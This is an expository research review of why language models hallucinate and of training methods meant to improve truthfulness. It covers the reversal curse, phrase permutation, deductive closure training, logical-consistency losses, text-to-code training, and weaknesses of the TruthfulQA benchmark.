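Longer training can't teach a model facts that are missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for this case, which builds on their more general result about classification errors. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. With at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate then satisfies

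error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is miscalibration. In the earlier birthday example, where 20% of the facts occur once, 100 million training examples would give an error rate of at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%, minus δ.

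The share of facts that occur only once matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about a fact that never occurred. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. A calibrated base model will often produce a plausible date for the people whose birthdays it missed.

The theorem applies to any training algorithm and isn't limited to transformers. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". The theorem helps explain why Hron and colleagues' models did so badly on unseen facts. The 5% error rate on facts the models had seen is a separate problem of incomplete memorisation.

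Triples don't get around the bound, because the proof already assumes that each fact has a single standard form. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several ways to state a fact. Structure is more likely to help by changing two other premises:

- **Unrelated answers.** If the facts follow rules, a model can work out some answers it never saw. Lu and colleagues' models could sometimes guess the longitude of an unseen company because its name contained the name of a region. Training on logical relations between facts might make more answers derivable, but it won't produce a stranger's birthday.
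- **Calibration.** A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" need not hallucinate at all. It isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the bound doesn't apply. But this uses the triples as a reference when answering, which is different from training on them.

Training on triples or reordered phrases doesn't change the incentive to guess, since nine of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, an error loses 9 points, so a model that is 30% confident would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average by guessing and zero by declining. Guessing would then raise the expected score only for a model that is more than 90% confident.

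### Learning a fact in only one direction

A model can also store a fact and fail to retrieve it. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, collected triples that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording of the question and wrong with another. The correct answer had been the model's top candidate in some earlier layer in about 78% of cases where the final answer was right, but only about 31% of cases where it was wrong. The researchers selected only triples with inconsistent answers, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

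The best-known retrieval failure is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that ordinary training is directional, so the sentence "A is B" trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B.

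A model might instead fail because of the relation itself, perhaps because it doesn't understand that "father" and "child" describe the same relation from opposite sides. To separate the two explanations, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, trained LLaMA-7B on 1,513 pairs of celebrities and parents. After learning sentences of the form "A's father is B", the model was 99.7% accurate on "Who is A's father?" and 92.5% on "Whose child is A?", which uses a different relation word but still goes from A to B. Accuracy was only 6.2% on "Who is B's child?", which goes from B to A. Adding worked examples of the reasoning to the prompt did not help.

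*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reached the same conclusion with models trained from scratch on short paragraphs made from triples about invented people. After training on "A is the father of B", the models could learn to answer "Who is the son of A?", but they did much worse when the question went from B to A. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text included in both orders.

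### Reordering whole phrases

Guo and colleagues wanted the model to practise both directions without anyone having to write the reversed facts. Their method, semantic-aware permutation training, first uses another language model to cut each sentence into units of meaning, such as names and phrases. During training, the sentence appears in its original order, with its units reversed, or with its units shuffled, each with a probability of one third. Tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. The example also includes simple word-by-word reversal, which approximates reversing the tokens:

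```
Original:        Karl Berg | is | the father of | Anna Berg
Words reversed:  Berg Anna of father the is Berg Karl
Units reversed:  Anna Berg | the father of | is | Karl Berg
Units shuffled:  the father of | Karl Berg | Anna Berg | is
```

Reversing individual tokens half the time barely improved accuracy on reversed questions. Token reversal puts the second name first, but it also reverses the order within each name. The model is trained to write "Berg Karl" after "Berg Anna", whereas a real question contains "Anna Berg" and requires the answer "Karl Berg".

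| Order of the training text | Taught "A's father is B", asked for B | Taught "A's father is B", asked for A | Taught "B is A's father", asked for A | Taught "B is A's father", asked for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 99.7% | 6.2% | 98.6% | 6.5% |
| Original or tokens reversed | 99.6% | 11.3% | 92.9% | 14.9% |
| Original, reversed or shuffled units | 97.8% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

The method also worked on invented people with descriptions such as "the first person to walk on Mars". When the training text gave the name before the description, models with ordinary training could not name anyone from a description, but models trained on reordered phrases named everyone. On a small set of question-and-answer pairs, accuracy in the untrained direction rose from 3% to 87%, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 100% to 90%.

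Guo and colleagues also tested blocks with a fixed number of words, which is a good control for whether finding real phrases helps. On the reversed question-and-answer pairs, accuracy was 52% with five-word blocks and 87% with units of meaning. In a shorter run on the invented people, however, four-word and five-word blocks did at least as well at retrieving names, with 95% and 97% accuracy compared with 95% for units of meaning. Units of meaning were clearly better only for reproducing the descriptions.

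Training on reordered phrases may confuse a model about who did what to whom, and these tests could miss that. Reversing the units of "The senator | attacked | the reporter" gives "the reporter | attacked | the senator", a grammatical sentence with the wrong attacker. A model can use the tag for reversed text to recover the original order, but not the tag for shuffled text. In the celebrity test, a model could usually succeed by recalling the other name in the pair, even if it had confused parent and child. Anyone using this method should also test for this confusion.

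### One stored fact or two?

Reordering could help a model form a single representation of a fact that works in both directions, or it could teach the reverse as a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* with a related method that trains a model to restore missing parts of a fact. For a decoder such as Gemma-3 4B, which reads from left to right, each example had a copy of the fact with a gap, followed by the complete fact for the model to predict. They compared the decoder with BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap.

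| Test of reversed facts | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model | Either model, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Both models used for the simple artificial facts were small and trained from scratch. Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on all three tests. The last column shows that restoring missing words helped only when the model had to practise predicting the first name, which is what a reversed question requires.

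Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were quite different. They also found no simple linear transformation that distinguished a reversal from a change to some other fact. They conclude that the models probably stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, although a more complicated link between them might exist.

Lu and colleagues had already found that learning the forward and reverse versions of the same facts was about as hard for their models as learning two unrelated sets. But in Basareh and colleagues' experiments with at least 360 facts, models needed less width to learn relations that hold in both directions, such as "sibling", than to learn random facts. This difference appeared only after extensive tuning, so very small models seem able to store the two directions together, but it is hard to get them to do so.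 In practice, a developer should expect the second direction to require extra training or memory.

Some newer methods reduce the reversal curse without reordering phrases. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. Zhu and colleagues found that a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, performed almost equally well in both directions.

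Training on reordered phrases provides better evidence that structure helps than most of the methods covered so far. It makes a learned fact easier to retrieve, and it outperforms a control that uses arbitrary blocks in most comparisons. But because the starting scores were near zero, the gains overstate how much a current model would improve. Large models' training data often states well-known facts in both directions, and in Calderon and colleagues' tests GPT-5's recall was only about 9 percentage points lower on reversed questions than on direct ones. Closing that gap would make the model more truthful only on questions it would otherwise have answered falsely rather than declined to answer. The reversal tests did not measure how often that happens.

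### Adding triples to ordinary training

Developers are more likely to mix triples into a larger body of text than to train on them alone. Lu and colleagues again ran the closest test, training models on company facts together with a classification task. The task was either judging whether one sentence follows from another or rating the sentiment of product reviews. The models memorised fewer facts than when trained on facts alone, and became slightly worse at classification. As with grammar exercises, adding material can prevent a model from learning something else.

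Adding all the triples at the end of training is a poor solution. When a model learned company longitudes and then book authors, its accuracy on longitudes fell from 20.9% to zero. In the opposite order, its accuracy on authors fell from 76.1% to zero. Mixing the facts throughout training should reduce this kind of forgetting. Fine-tuning on new facts may also increase hallucinations. In a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, it reduced them at first but later increased them.

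The wording of the facts also matters. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could apply rules such as "if A is B's father, B is A's son" to new people named in the prompt. Accuracy was 13.5% when the training text gave one version of each group of facts and 95% when it gave ten. The ten versions also provided more text, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits Shaib and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to rely on a sentence pattern when each kind of fact always appears in the same pattern.

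A developer who wants a model to memorise a limited set of facts should therefore write each triple as several different sentences, put the names in both orders, and spread the sentences through training. For a large or frequently changing database, looking up the relevant triple when a question arrives makes more sense. Hron et al. and Lu et al. both suggest retrieval as a more efficient alternative to memorising everything. With retrieval, the system can also say that it doesn't know when a record is missing.

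## Training a model to keep its statements consistent

A triple records one fact, so a model trained on triples may not connect the facts to each other. It could learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still agree when someone says that Sydney is. Researchers have tried training models on relations between statements, so that a model that accepts one statement also accepts what follows from it and rejects what contradicts it. These methods can make models more consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so its truthfulness depends heavily on where the statements treated as true come from.

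### Choosing the most probable consistent set

A model may be better at judging how two statements are related than at judging whether either is true. For example, it might not know how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but still recognise that "Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977" rules out his having lived in the 21st century. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use this ability to produce training data. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Their method, DCT, works as follows:

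1. The process starts with seed statements, which come either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. The model writes some statements that each seed implies and some that contradict it. In some versions, it then double-checks these relations and discards the doubtful ones.
3. A prompt asks the model to label each statement, including the seed, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".
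4. A program considers every way of labelling the statements and picks the most probable one that respects the implications and contradictions.
5. Fine-tuning trains the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, the statements marked false also become training examples, with "false" as the correct verdict.

The score of a labelling T in step 4 is

score(T) = c(T) × p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

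where p(tⱼ) is the probability the model gives to the label of statement j, and c(T) is 1 if the labelling is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the model produces the seed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and gives it a 0.6 probability of being true. It derives "Australia's capital is in New South Wales", to which it gives 0.3, and writes the contradiction "Canberra is the capital of Australia", to which it gives 0.8. These illustrative numbers produce the following scores:

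| Sydney (seed) | New South Wales | Canberra | Product of probabilities | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.336 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.224 | yes |
| true | true | true | 0.144 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.096 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.084 | no |
| false | false | false | 0.056 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.036 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.024 | yes |

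If the program labelled each statement separately, it would choose the first row, which makes both cities the capital. The best consistent labelling is the second row, so the model trains on the statement about Canberra and learns to reject its own seed. The fourth row counts as consistent even though Canberra is not in New South Wales, because the program checks each generated statement only against the seed, not against the others.

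The method corrected the seed because the model's other beliefs outweighed its mistake. If the three probabilities had been 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the best labelling would have kept Sydney as the capital, with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The model would then have trained on two false statements. With a trusted seed such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the program fixes the seed's label as true and discards any statement that conflicts with it.

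Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of DCT, without the consistency check, can improve a model's answer to a question if two conditions hold. The model must answer related seed questions correctly often enough, and seeing a correct seed answer must raise its chance of answering the new question correctly by enough. For example, if at least 80% of its seed answers are right, seeing a correct one must multiply that chance by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 on average. The first condition is likely to fail for common misconceptions, and the researchers say it may not hold for TruthfulQA.

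### Learning from its own statements or from trusted ones

The main test used CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and other entities. The model had to label each claim true or false. All the experiments used Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Trusted claims | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 4 | 0 | 71.7% |
| Its own seeds only | 0 | 93 | 80.0% |
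| Its own seeds, implications and contradictions | 0 | 586 | 83.5% |
| The same, without the consistency check | 0 | 586 | 77.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on trusted claims | 20 | 0 | 77.2% |
| Trusted seeds, implications and contradictions | 20 | 40 | 80.6% |
| The same, double-checked | 20 | 14 | 81.7% |
| Trusted and self-generated data together | 20 | 586 | 84.9% |

Without any trusted seeds, DCT raised accuracy by 11.8 points. Training on the model's own seeds alone, with no implications or contradictions, raised it by 8.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice at labelling claims. When the training included implications and contradictions, accuracy was significantly lower without the consistency check.

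Models trained using trusted seeds scored 3 to 5 points higher than models with ordinary fine-tuning, though results varied by about as much between runs. They scored slightly lower than the model trained on its own statements, but they had far fewer training examples. Combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

In another experiment, the model generated training statements related to the test claims, without seeing the claims' labels. Training on these related statements alone gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, but raised it to 85.5% when the model double-checked them. Here too, the logical relations added little beyond the benefit of training on more statements about the relevant topics.

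Akyürek and colleagues also tested the models trained without trusted seeds on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The published scores don't include the share of pairs where the model called both claims false, but one can calculate it from the other columns.

| Training | Called both true | Called both false | Both labels right | Accuracy |
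|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Its own seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Adding contradictions to the seeds made the model much less likely to accept both claims in a pair, but no more accurate. The share of pairs in which it accepted both claims fell by 8.4 points, while the share in which it rejected both rose by 8.0. Rejecting both claims is consistent, since Zendaya could have been raised in a third country, but one of the two labels is still wrong.

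### Carrying a new fact through to its consequences

DCT can also update a model with new facts. If a country gets a new prime minister, the model should also change its answers about the prime minister's spouse. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a benchmark that gives a model invented changes to the world and then asks questions that combine each change with other facts. DCT treats the changes as trusted seeds. In one version of DCT, the model first lists related facts that it already knows and draws consequences from those too.

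| Method | 10 changes | 100 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Storing the changes and looking them up | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT, implications only | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, with related facts as well | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

DCT with related facts did best, although most of its answers were still wrong. An answer counts as right on this test if it fits a change the researchers know to be false. The experiment therefore shows that DCT can spread a trusted statement through a model's knowledge, and DCT would spread a mistake in the trusted source the same way.

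Many of the "deductions" were not valid. In one case, the change was that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a Finnish bat-and-ball game, and the model generated the invalid implication that he was born in Finland. When the researchers checked samples by hand, only 30% to 36% of the implications for this test followed strictly, though they judged 69% to 78% plausible. Double-checking helped only a little. In a sample of 100 statements generated from CREAK claims, 74 were valid. The model kept 33 after double-checking, of which 27 were valid, so it discarded 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

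DCT also reduced the reversal curse without anyone reordering the text. After training on statements like "A's mother is B", accuracy at naming the child rose from 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 48.3% with DCT. The model had written the reversed fact itself for 22% of such statements, so part of this gain comes from training on the fact in both directions. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

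### A training penalty for breaking a rule

Another approach writes the rule into the training objective, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) want to fix contradictions like one from Llama-2-70B, which answered "true" both when they asked whether an albatross is an organism and when they asked whether it is not one.

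Their method asks the model about each fact in a rule and records the probability of a positive answer. For a rule α, the loss is

L(α) = −log Σ ∏ pⱼ(zⱼ),

where the sum covers every combination z of true and false that satisfies the rule, and pⱼ(zⱼ) is the probability the model gives to fact j having the value zⱼ. The sum is the probability that the rule holds, if the model's answers are independent. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns. A rule about 20 facts has more than a million combinations, so they use a program that turns each rule into a compact circuit and computes the sum without listing them all.

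Take the rule "A implies B", where A is "a daffodil is a flower" and B is "a daffodil is mortal". The only combination that breaks it is A true and B false, so

P(rule holds) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B)).

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.4, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.78. The model can reduce this loss by becoming more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. Lowering P(A) to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.06, even though A is true.

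The rule alone barely favors either of these two solutions. If each probability could move independently, training would mostly change the belief the model holds less firmly. Here that belief is B, so the model would probably improve. But if the model were unsure whether daffodils are flowers and confident that they are not mortal, training would mostly lower the probability of A.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, states that the loss "can hinder factuality". It addresses this by adding trusted facts to the rule. If a database lists A as true, the only acceptable combination is A and B both true, and the loss becomes −log [P(A) × P(B)].

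| Model's beliefs | P(A) | P(B) | Loss, rule only | Loss, rule and trusted fact A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Rejects A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3.22 |
| Accepts B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The new loss heavily penalizes the model for rejecting A. It equals −log P(A) − log P(B), which is the ordinary loss for training on A and B as two true facts. In this case, then, the rule only adds B as a training fact. A developer could get the same effect by deriving B with a short program and adding it to the training set.

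The derived facts can only be as reliable as the rules. One example rule from the earlier version, "If something is a bird, it can fly", leads from the true fact that a penguin is a bird to the false conclusion that a penguin can fly. Calanzone and colleagues assume that the rules in the database are correct.

### When consistency and factual accuracy come apart

The experiments used BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts about entities such as animals and plants, along with 2,224 rules connecting them. Training used up to 1,072 facts about seven entities, and testing used 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The first model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In the table, a rule counts as broken when the model accepts the rule's first part but rejects the second.

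| Method | Training facts | Factual F1 | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Separate program corrects the answers | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 796, mostly without consequences | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Logical loss | the same 796, with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 107 of all kinds | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Logical loss | about 107 of all kinds, with rules | 0.89 | 0.93 |

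Ordinary fine-tuning failed with the 796 facts, which makes the logical loss look far better by comparison. About 90% of the facts in the data were false, such as "a computer is a bird", and the fine-tuned model learned to call nearly everything false. With a random sample of only about 107 facts of all kinds, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.91. There, the logical loss made the model slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate. The logical loss helped more with half as many facts, scoring 0.81 against 0.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also beat the program that corrects answers afterwards and, unlike that program, adds no computation when the model is in use.

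Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on different rules. Under the negation rule, a statement and its negation must get opposite answers. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Factual F1 | Keeps implications | Keeps negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule with trusted facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
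| Both rules with trusted facts | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on the negation rule made the model more consistent about negation but lowered its factual score from 0.27 to 0.22, according to the paper's table, although the text describes the change as an improvement. Training on implications with trusted facts raised the factual score to almost perfect, but the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It may have learned to ignore "not" or to prefer one answer. Either way, a user who asked whether an albatross is *not* a bird would probably have received a false answer, and the factual score did not count such errors.

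Combining both rules gave the best overall balance, but factual F1 was 23 points lower than with implications alone. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose from 52 to 62, so it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't harm fluency. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the combined rules raised the factual score from 0.45 to 0.73 and perplexity did not change.

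The combined training also transferred to new entities to some extent. After learning facts and rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, Llama-2-7B scored 0.72 at judging whether 432 subcategories share their properties, compared with 0.47 when it received only worked examples. But its consistency with reversed implications ("if it is not mortal, it is not a flower") was 0.59, compared with 0.84 for the original model without examples.

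In almost all of these tests, the model judges a short statement. A model that labels statements more consistently may still write false ones when it answers freely, and neither research group used TruthfulQA to test this.

### Rewriting Wikipedia as code

A program that contradicts itself often fails to run or produces the wrong output. A third approach tries to carry this strictness over to ordinary writing. *MIH-TCCT* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to translate between Wikipedia passages and Python.

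GPT-3.5 first selected passages that describe events, which made up about 54% of a sample. The model being trained then turned each passage into classes, which define types of thing, and objects, which are particular things of those types. One passage describes how two friends founded a publishing company. In simplified form, its code looks like this:

```
mitra = Person("Gajendrakumar Mitra")
ghosh = Person("Sumathanath Ghosh")
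firm = PublishingCompany(
    name="Mitra & Ghosh Publishers",
    founders=[mitra, ghosh],
    established="March 9, 1934")
```

To check the code, the model rewrites the passage, replacing names and dates with references to the code, such as `firm.established`. A Python interpreter then runs the code and fills in the values, so a wrong date in the code also appears in the rewritten passage. The researchers keep the example only if the word overlap between the filled-in passage and the original is above 0.85. They then train the model to write code from text and text from code, and run the whole cycle three times.

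This check catches missing or incorrect details better than reversed roles. If the code swapped the senator and the reporter once in a 25-word passage, the overlap score would still be about 0.96. The original passage is also in the model's input when it writes the sentence with references, so the sentence may include relations that the code left out. And because the check uses Wikipedia as its standard, code that accurately reproduces a Wikipedia error passes.

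You et al. tested the models on summarising news articles and on HaluEval, a question-answering test for hallucinations. Other trained models scored the outputs. The table shows either the percentage of outputs judged consistent or hallucinated, or the equivalent average score.

| Model | Method | Consistency of summaries (higher is better) | Hallucination in answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
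| Llama 3.1 | Original | 86.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Instruction to be consistent | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Code training | 91.1 | 7.6 |
| Ministral | Original | 87.3 | 9.2 |
| Ministral | Instruction to be consistent | 88.0 | 8.1 |
| Ministral | Code training | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Original | 83.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Instruction to be consistent | 84.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Code training | 90.7 | 9.2 |

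Code training raised the consistency of summaries by 3.7 to 6.9 points and lowered the hallucination score by 1.3 to 4.9 points. For question answering, a simple instruction in the prompt achieved between half and four-fifths of the reduction without any training, but it did much less for summaries. Code training also lowered the relevance of the summaries by 1.9 to 4.2 points. This may explain part of the improvement, because a summary that leaves out important but difficult material has fewer chances to contradict the article.

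*FACT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with much the same team and design, reports that alternating between text and code reduced inconsistent hallucinations by 2.7% to 8.0% across three models and four datasets, and improved overall performance by 2.5% to 6.1%. The abstract doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If a model hallucinates in 12.5% of its answers, a reduction of 8 percentage points would leave 4.5%, while a relative reduction of 8% would leave 11.5%. Percentage points seem more likely, but this is only a guess from a similar experiment. In *MIH-TCCT*, the relative reductions in the hallucination score were between 14% and 39%, well above *FACT*'s range.

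Both papers define an inconsistent hallucination as text that contradicts either the input or something the model wrote earlier. The rate of these hallucinations therefore measures faithfulness to the input and self-consistency, and a lower rate doesn't show that a model says fewer false things about the world. On HaluEval, You et al. did not score whether the answers were correct.

### Code structure or more practice with Wikipedia?

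The code-trained models also received extra training on Wikipedia, and *MIH-TCCT* does not include a model trained on the same passages without code. Turning the code back into text gives a model practice at writing factual prose that agrees with given details, much as a faithful summary must. Those details could just as well be supplied as triples or a plain list.

The paper's partial versions of the method don't settle this, because they all used both code and Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1, removing the selection of event passages lowered the consistency measures by an average of 1.0 point, and removing the quality check lowered them by 0.9. The largest drop, 1.9 points, came when the model was trained only to write code from text and not also text from code, so writing text from code was an important part of the method.

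When Glavaš and Vulić compared parsing practice with training on plain text, the plain text usually accounted for most of the gain, which gives some reason to doubt that structure is responsible here. A fair test would be to train one model on the selected passages as they are, and another to rewrite them from unordered lists of their names, dates and events. If the code-trained model were still clearly more consistent than both, the structure of the code would be the likely reason. No independent replication of MIH-TCCT or FACT seems to include this comparison yet.

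## Testing whether structure caused a gain in truthfulness

The key comparison is missing for other methods as well as for code training. Adding structure to a model usually also changes how much it computes, how long it trains or how its input is worded, and any of these could change its answers. A good test separates these effects from the effect of structure, measures false statements directly, and includes enough questions to tell a small gain from chance.

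### A test protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether fine-tuning a model on text with dependency trees makes it more truthful. The steps for testing this also work, with small changes, for parses in prompts.

1. Choose the main outcome in advance, such as the share of questions answered falsely. This keeps a chance result among many measures from looking like a finding, and makes it harder to pass off better grammar or consistency as truthfulness.
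2. Tune the text-only baseline as carefully as the model with trees, using the same examples and trying the same learning rates. Otherwise the trees may get credit for fixing a badly trained model. One 12-point gain from AMR vanished when other researchers trained the baseline properly.
3. Match the computation. If the trees double the length of the input, give another model enough pause tokens to double it too. Without this control, extra computation can look like a benefit of syntax, as it did for bracketed pretraining text.
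4. Train a model on scrambled trees, with the same number of links and the same labels attached to the wrong words. If it does equally well, the gain didn't depend on correct grammar. The trees should be scrambled in both training and testing, because a model trained on good trees may do badly with scrambled ones simply because they mislead it.
5. Include a plain rewrite, made by a person or a language model without a parser. If this works as well as the tree, the benefit came from clearer wording.
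6. Vary the quality of the parses, ideally from human-made trees to a weak parser's. A test with only human-made trees can make the method look better than it will be in use. A test with only a bad parser can make structure look useless when the parser was at fault.
7. Train every version with at least five random seeds and report all the runs, so that one lucky run doesn't pass for an effect of the method.
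8. Count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. A model that declines more often makes fewer false statements without knowing anything more. A model that guesses more often can get more questions right and also make more false statements.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers prompted a language model to split sentences from biographies into short claims, then counted how many of the claims the original sentences supported. With a dependency parse in the prompt, the model produced 27.1 supported claims per biography, compared with 20.0 for a plain prompt from earlier work. A paper that compared just these two could have reported a large gain from parsing. But two other plain prompts produced about 32, and one with better worked examples produced 42.3. The comparison was somewhat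 unfair to the parse prompt, because the parses took up so much space that it had only two worked examples, while the three prompts that beat it had eight.

A developer on a small budget can start with steps 1, 5 and 8, which need no extra training. If a plain rewrite does as well as the parse, there is little reason to pay for the other steps.

### What is wrong with TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the obvious benchmark for this purpose, has serious weaknesses. In the multiple-choice version, the form of an answer can reveal whether it is true. That version originally scored each answer separately by its probability, but *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that people later began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model look for the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the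 questions.

The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions, but it has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length, hedging and number of negations. Without access to the questions, the classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is a particular concern when testing linguistic structure, because a method that makes negation more prominent might raise the score without making the model more truthful.

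In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on half of the pairs in the new version and tested it on the rest, also without the questions. It scored 83%. Some of that score may reflect real knowledge, since a model can often recognise a misconception without seeing the question. The six-feature result is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than this score.

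Namjoo and colleagues partly fixed this by removing the pairs that did most to make the surface features useful, which left 476 pairs and reduced their classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen models rank in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one (a correlation of 0.915). However, a small gain is harder to detect with fewer questions, and models may have seen these questions in training.

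Free-form answers avoid the problem of answer choices, but they have to be graded. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 as a judge, and it agreed with human ratings on 90–96% of answers from models it had not been trained on. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that this judge is no longer available because OpenAI withdrew the underlying model. Newer studies therefore use substitutes. Even a judge with 95% accuracy would make about 41 mistakes on 817 questions. Many of these mistakes will cancel out if they affect both versions of a model equally, but not if the judge is biased toward one version's style.

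Giving the judge a reference answer helps. Chandak and colleagues tested this on maths questions that a program could grade reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program, the model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it judged answers against a reference and 0.72 when it judged them without one. But some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are doubtful. In one example from *HalluLens*, the expected answer is that "WIKI" does not stand for anything, so a model that correctly traces the word to the Hawaiian "wikiwiki" gets no credit. *HalluLens* also found that multiple-choice scoring had marked Llama-3.1-405B wrong on over 200 items, about a quarter of the benchmark, where its answers could have been right.

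TruthfulQA also rewards refusals, and some papers make this hard to see. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a method that changes how a model chooses its next token. It raised the share of Llama-3-70B's answers judged true from 88.7% to 89.2%, but refusals rose from 53.1% to 56.8%, and the share judged both true and informative fell from 66.5% to 49.1%. Someone who saw only the first result would think the method had helped. The other figures are suspicious because a model that refuses 53% of questions can answer at most 47% informatively, so the judge must have counted many refusals as informative.

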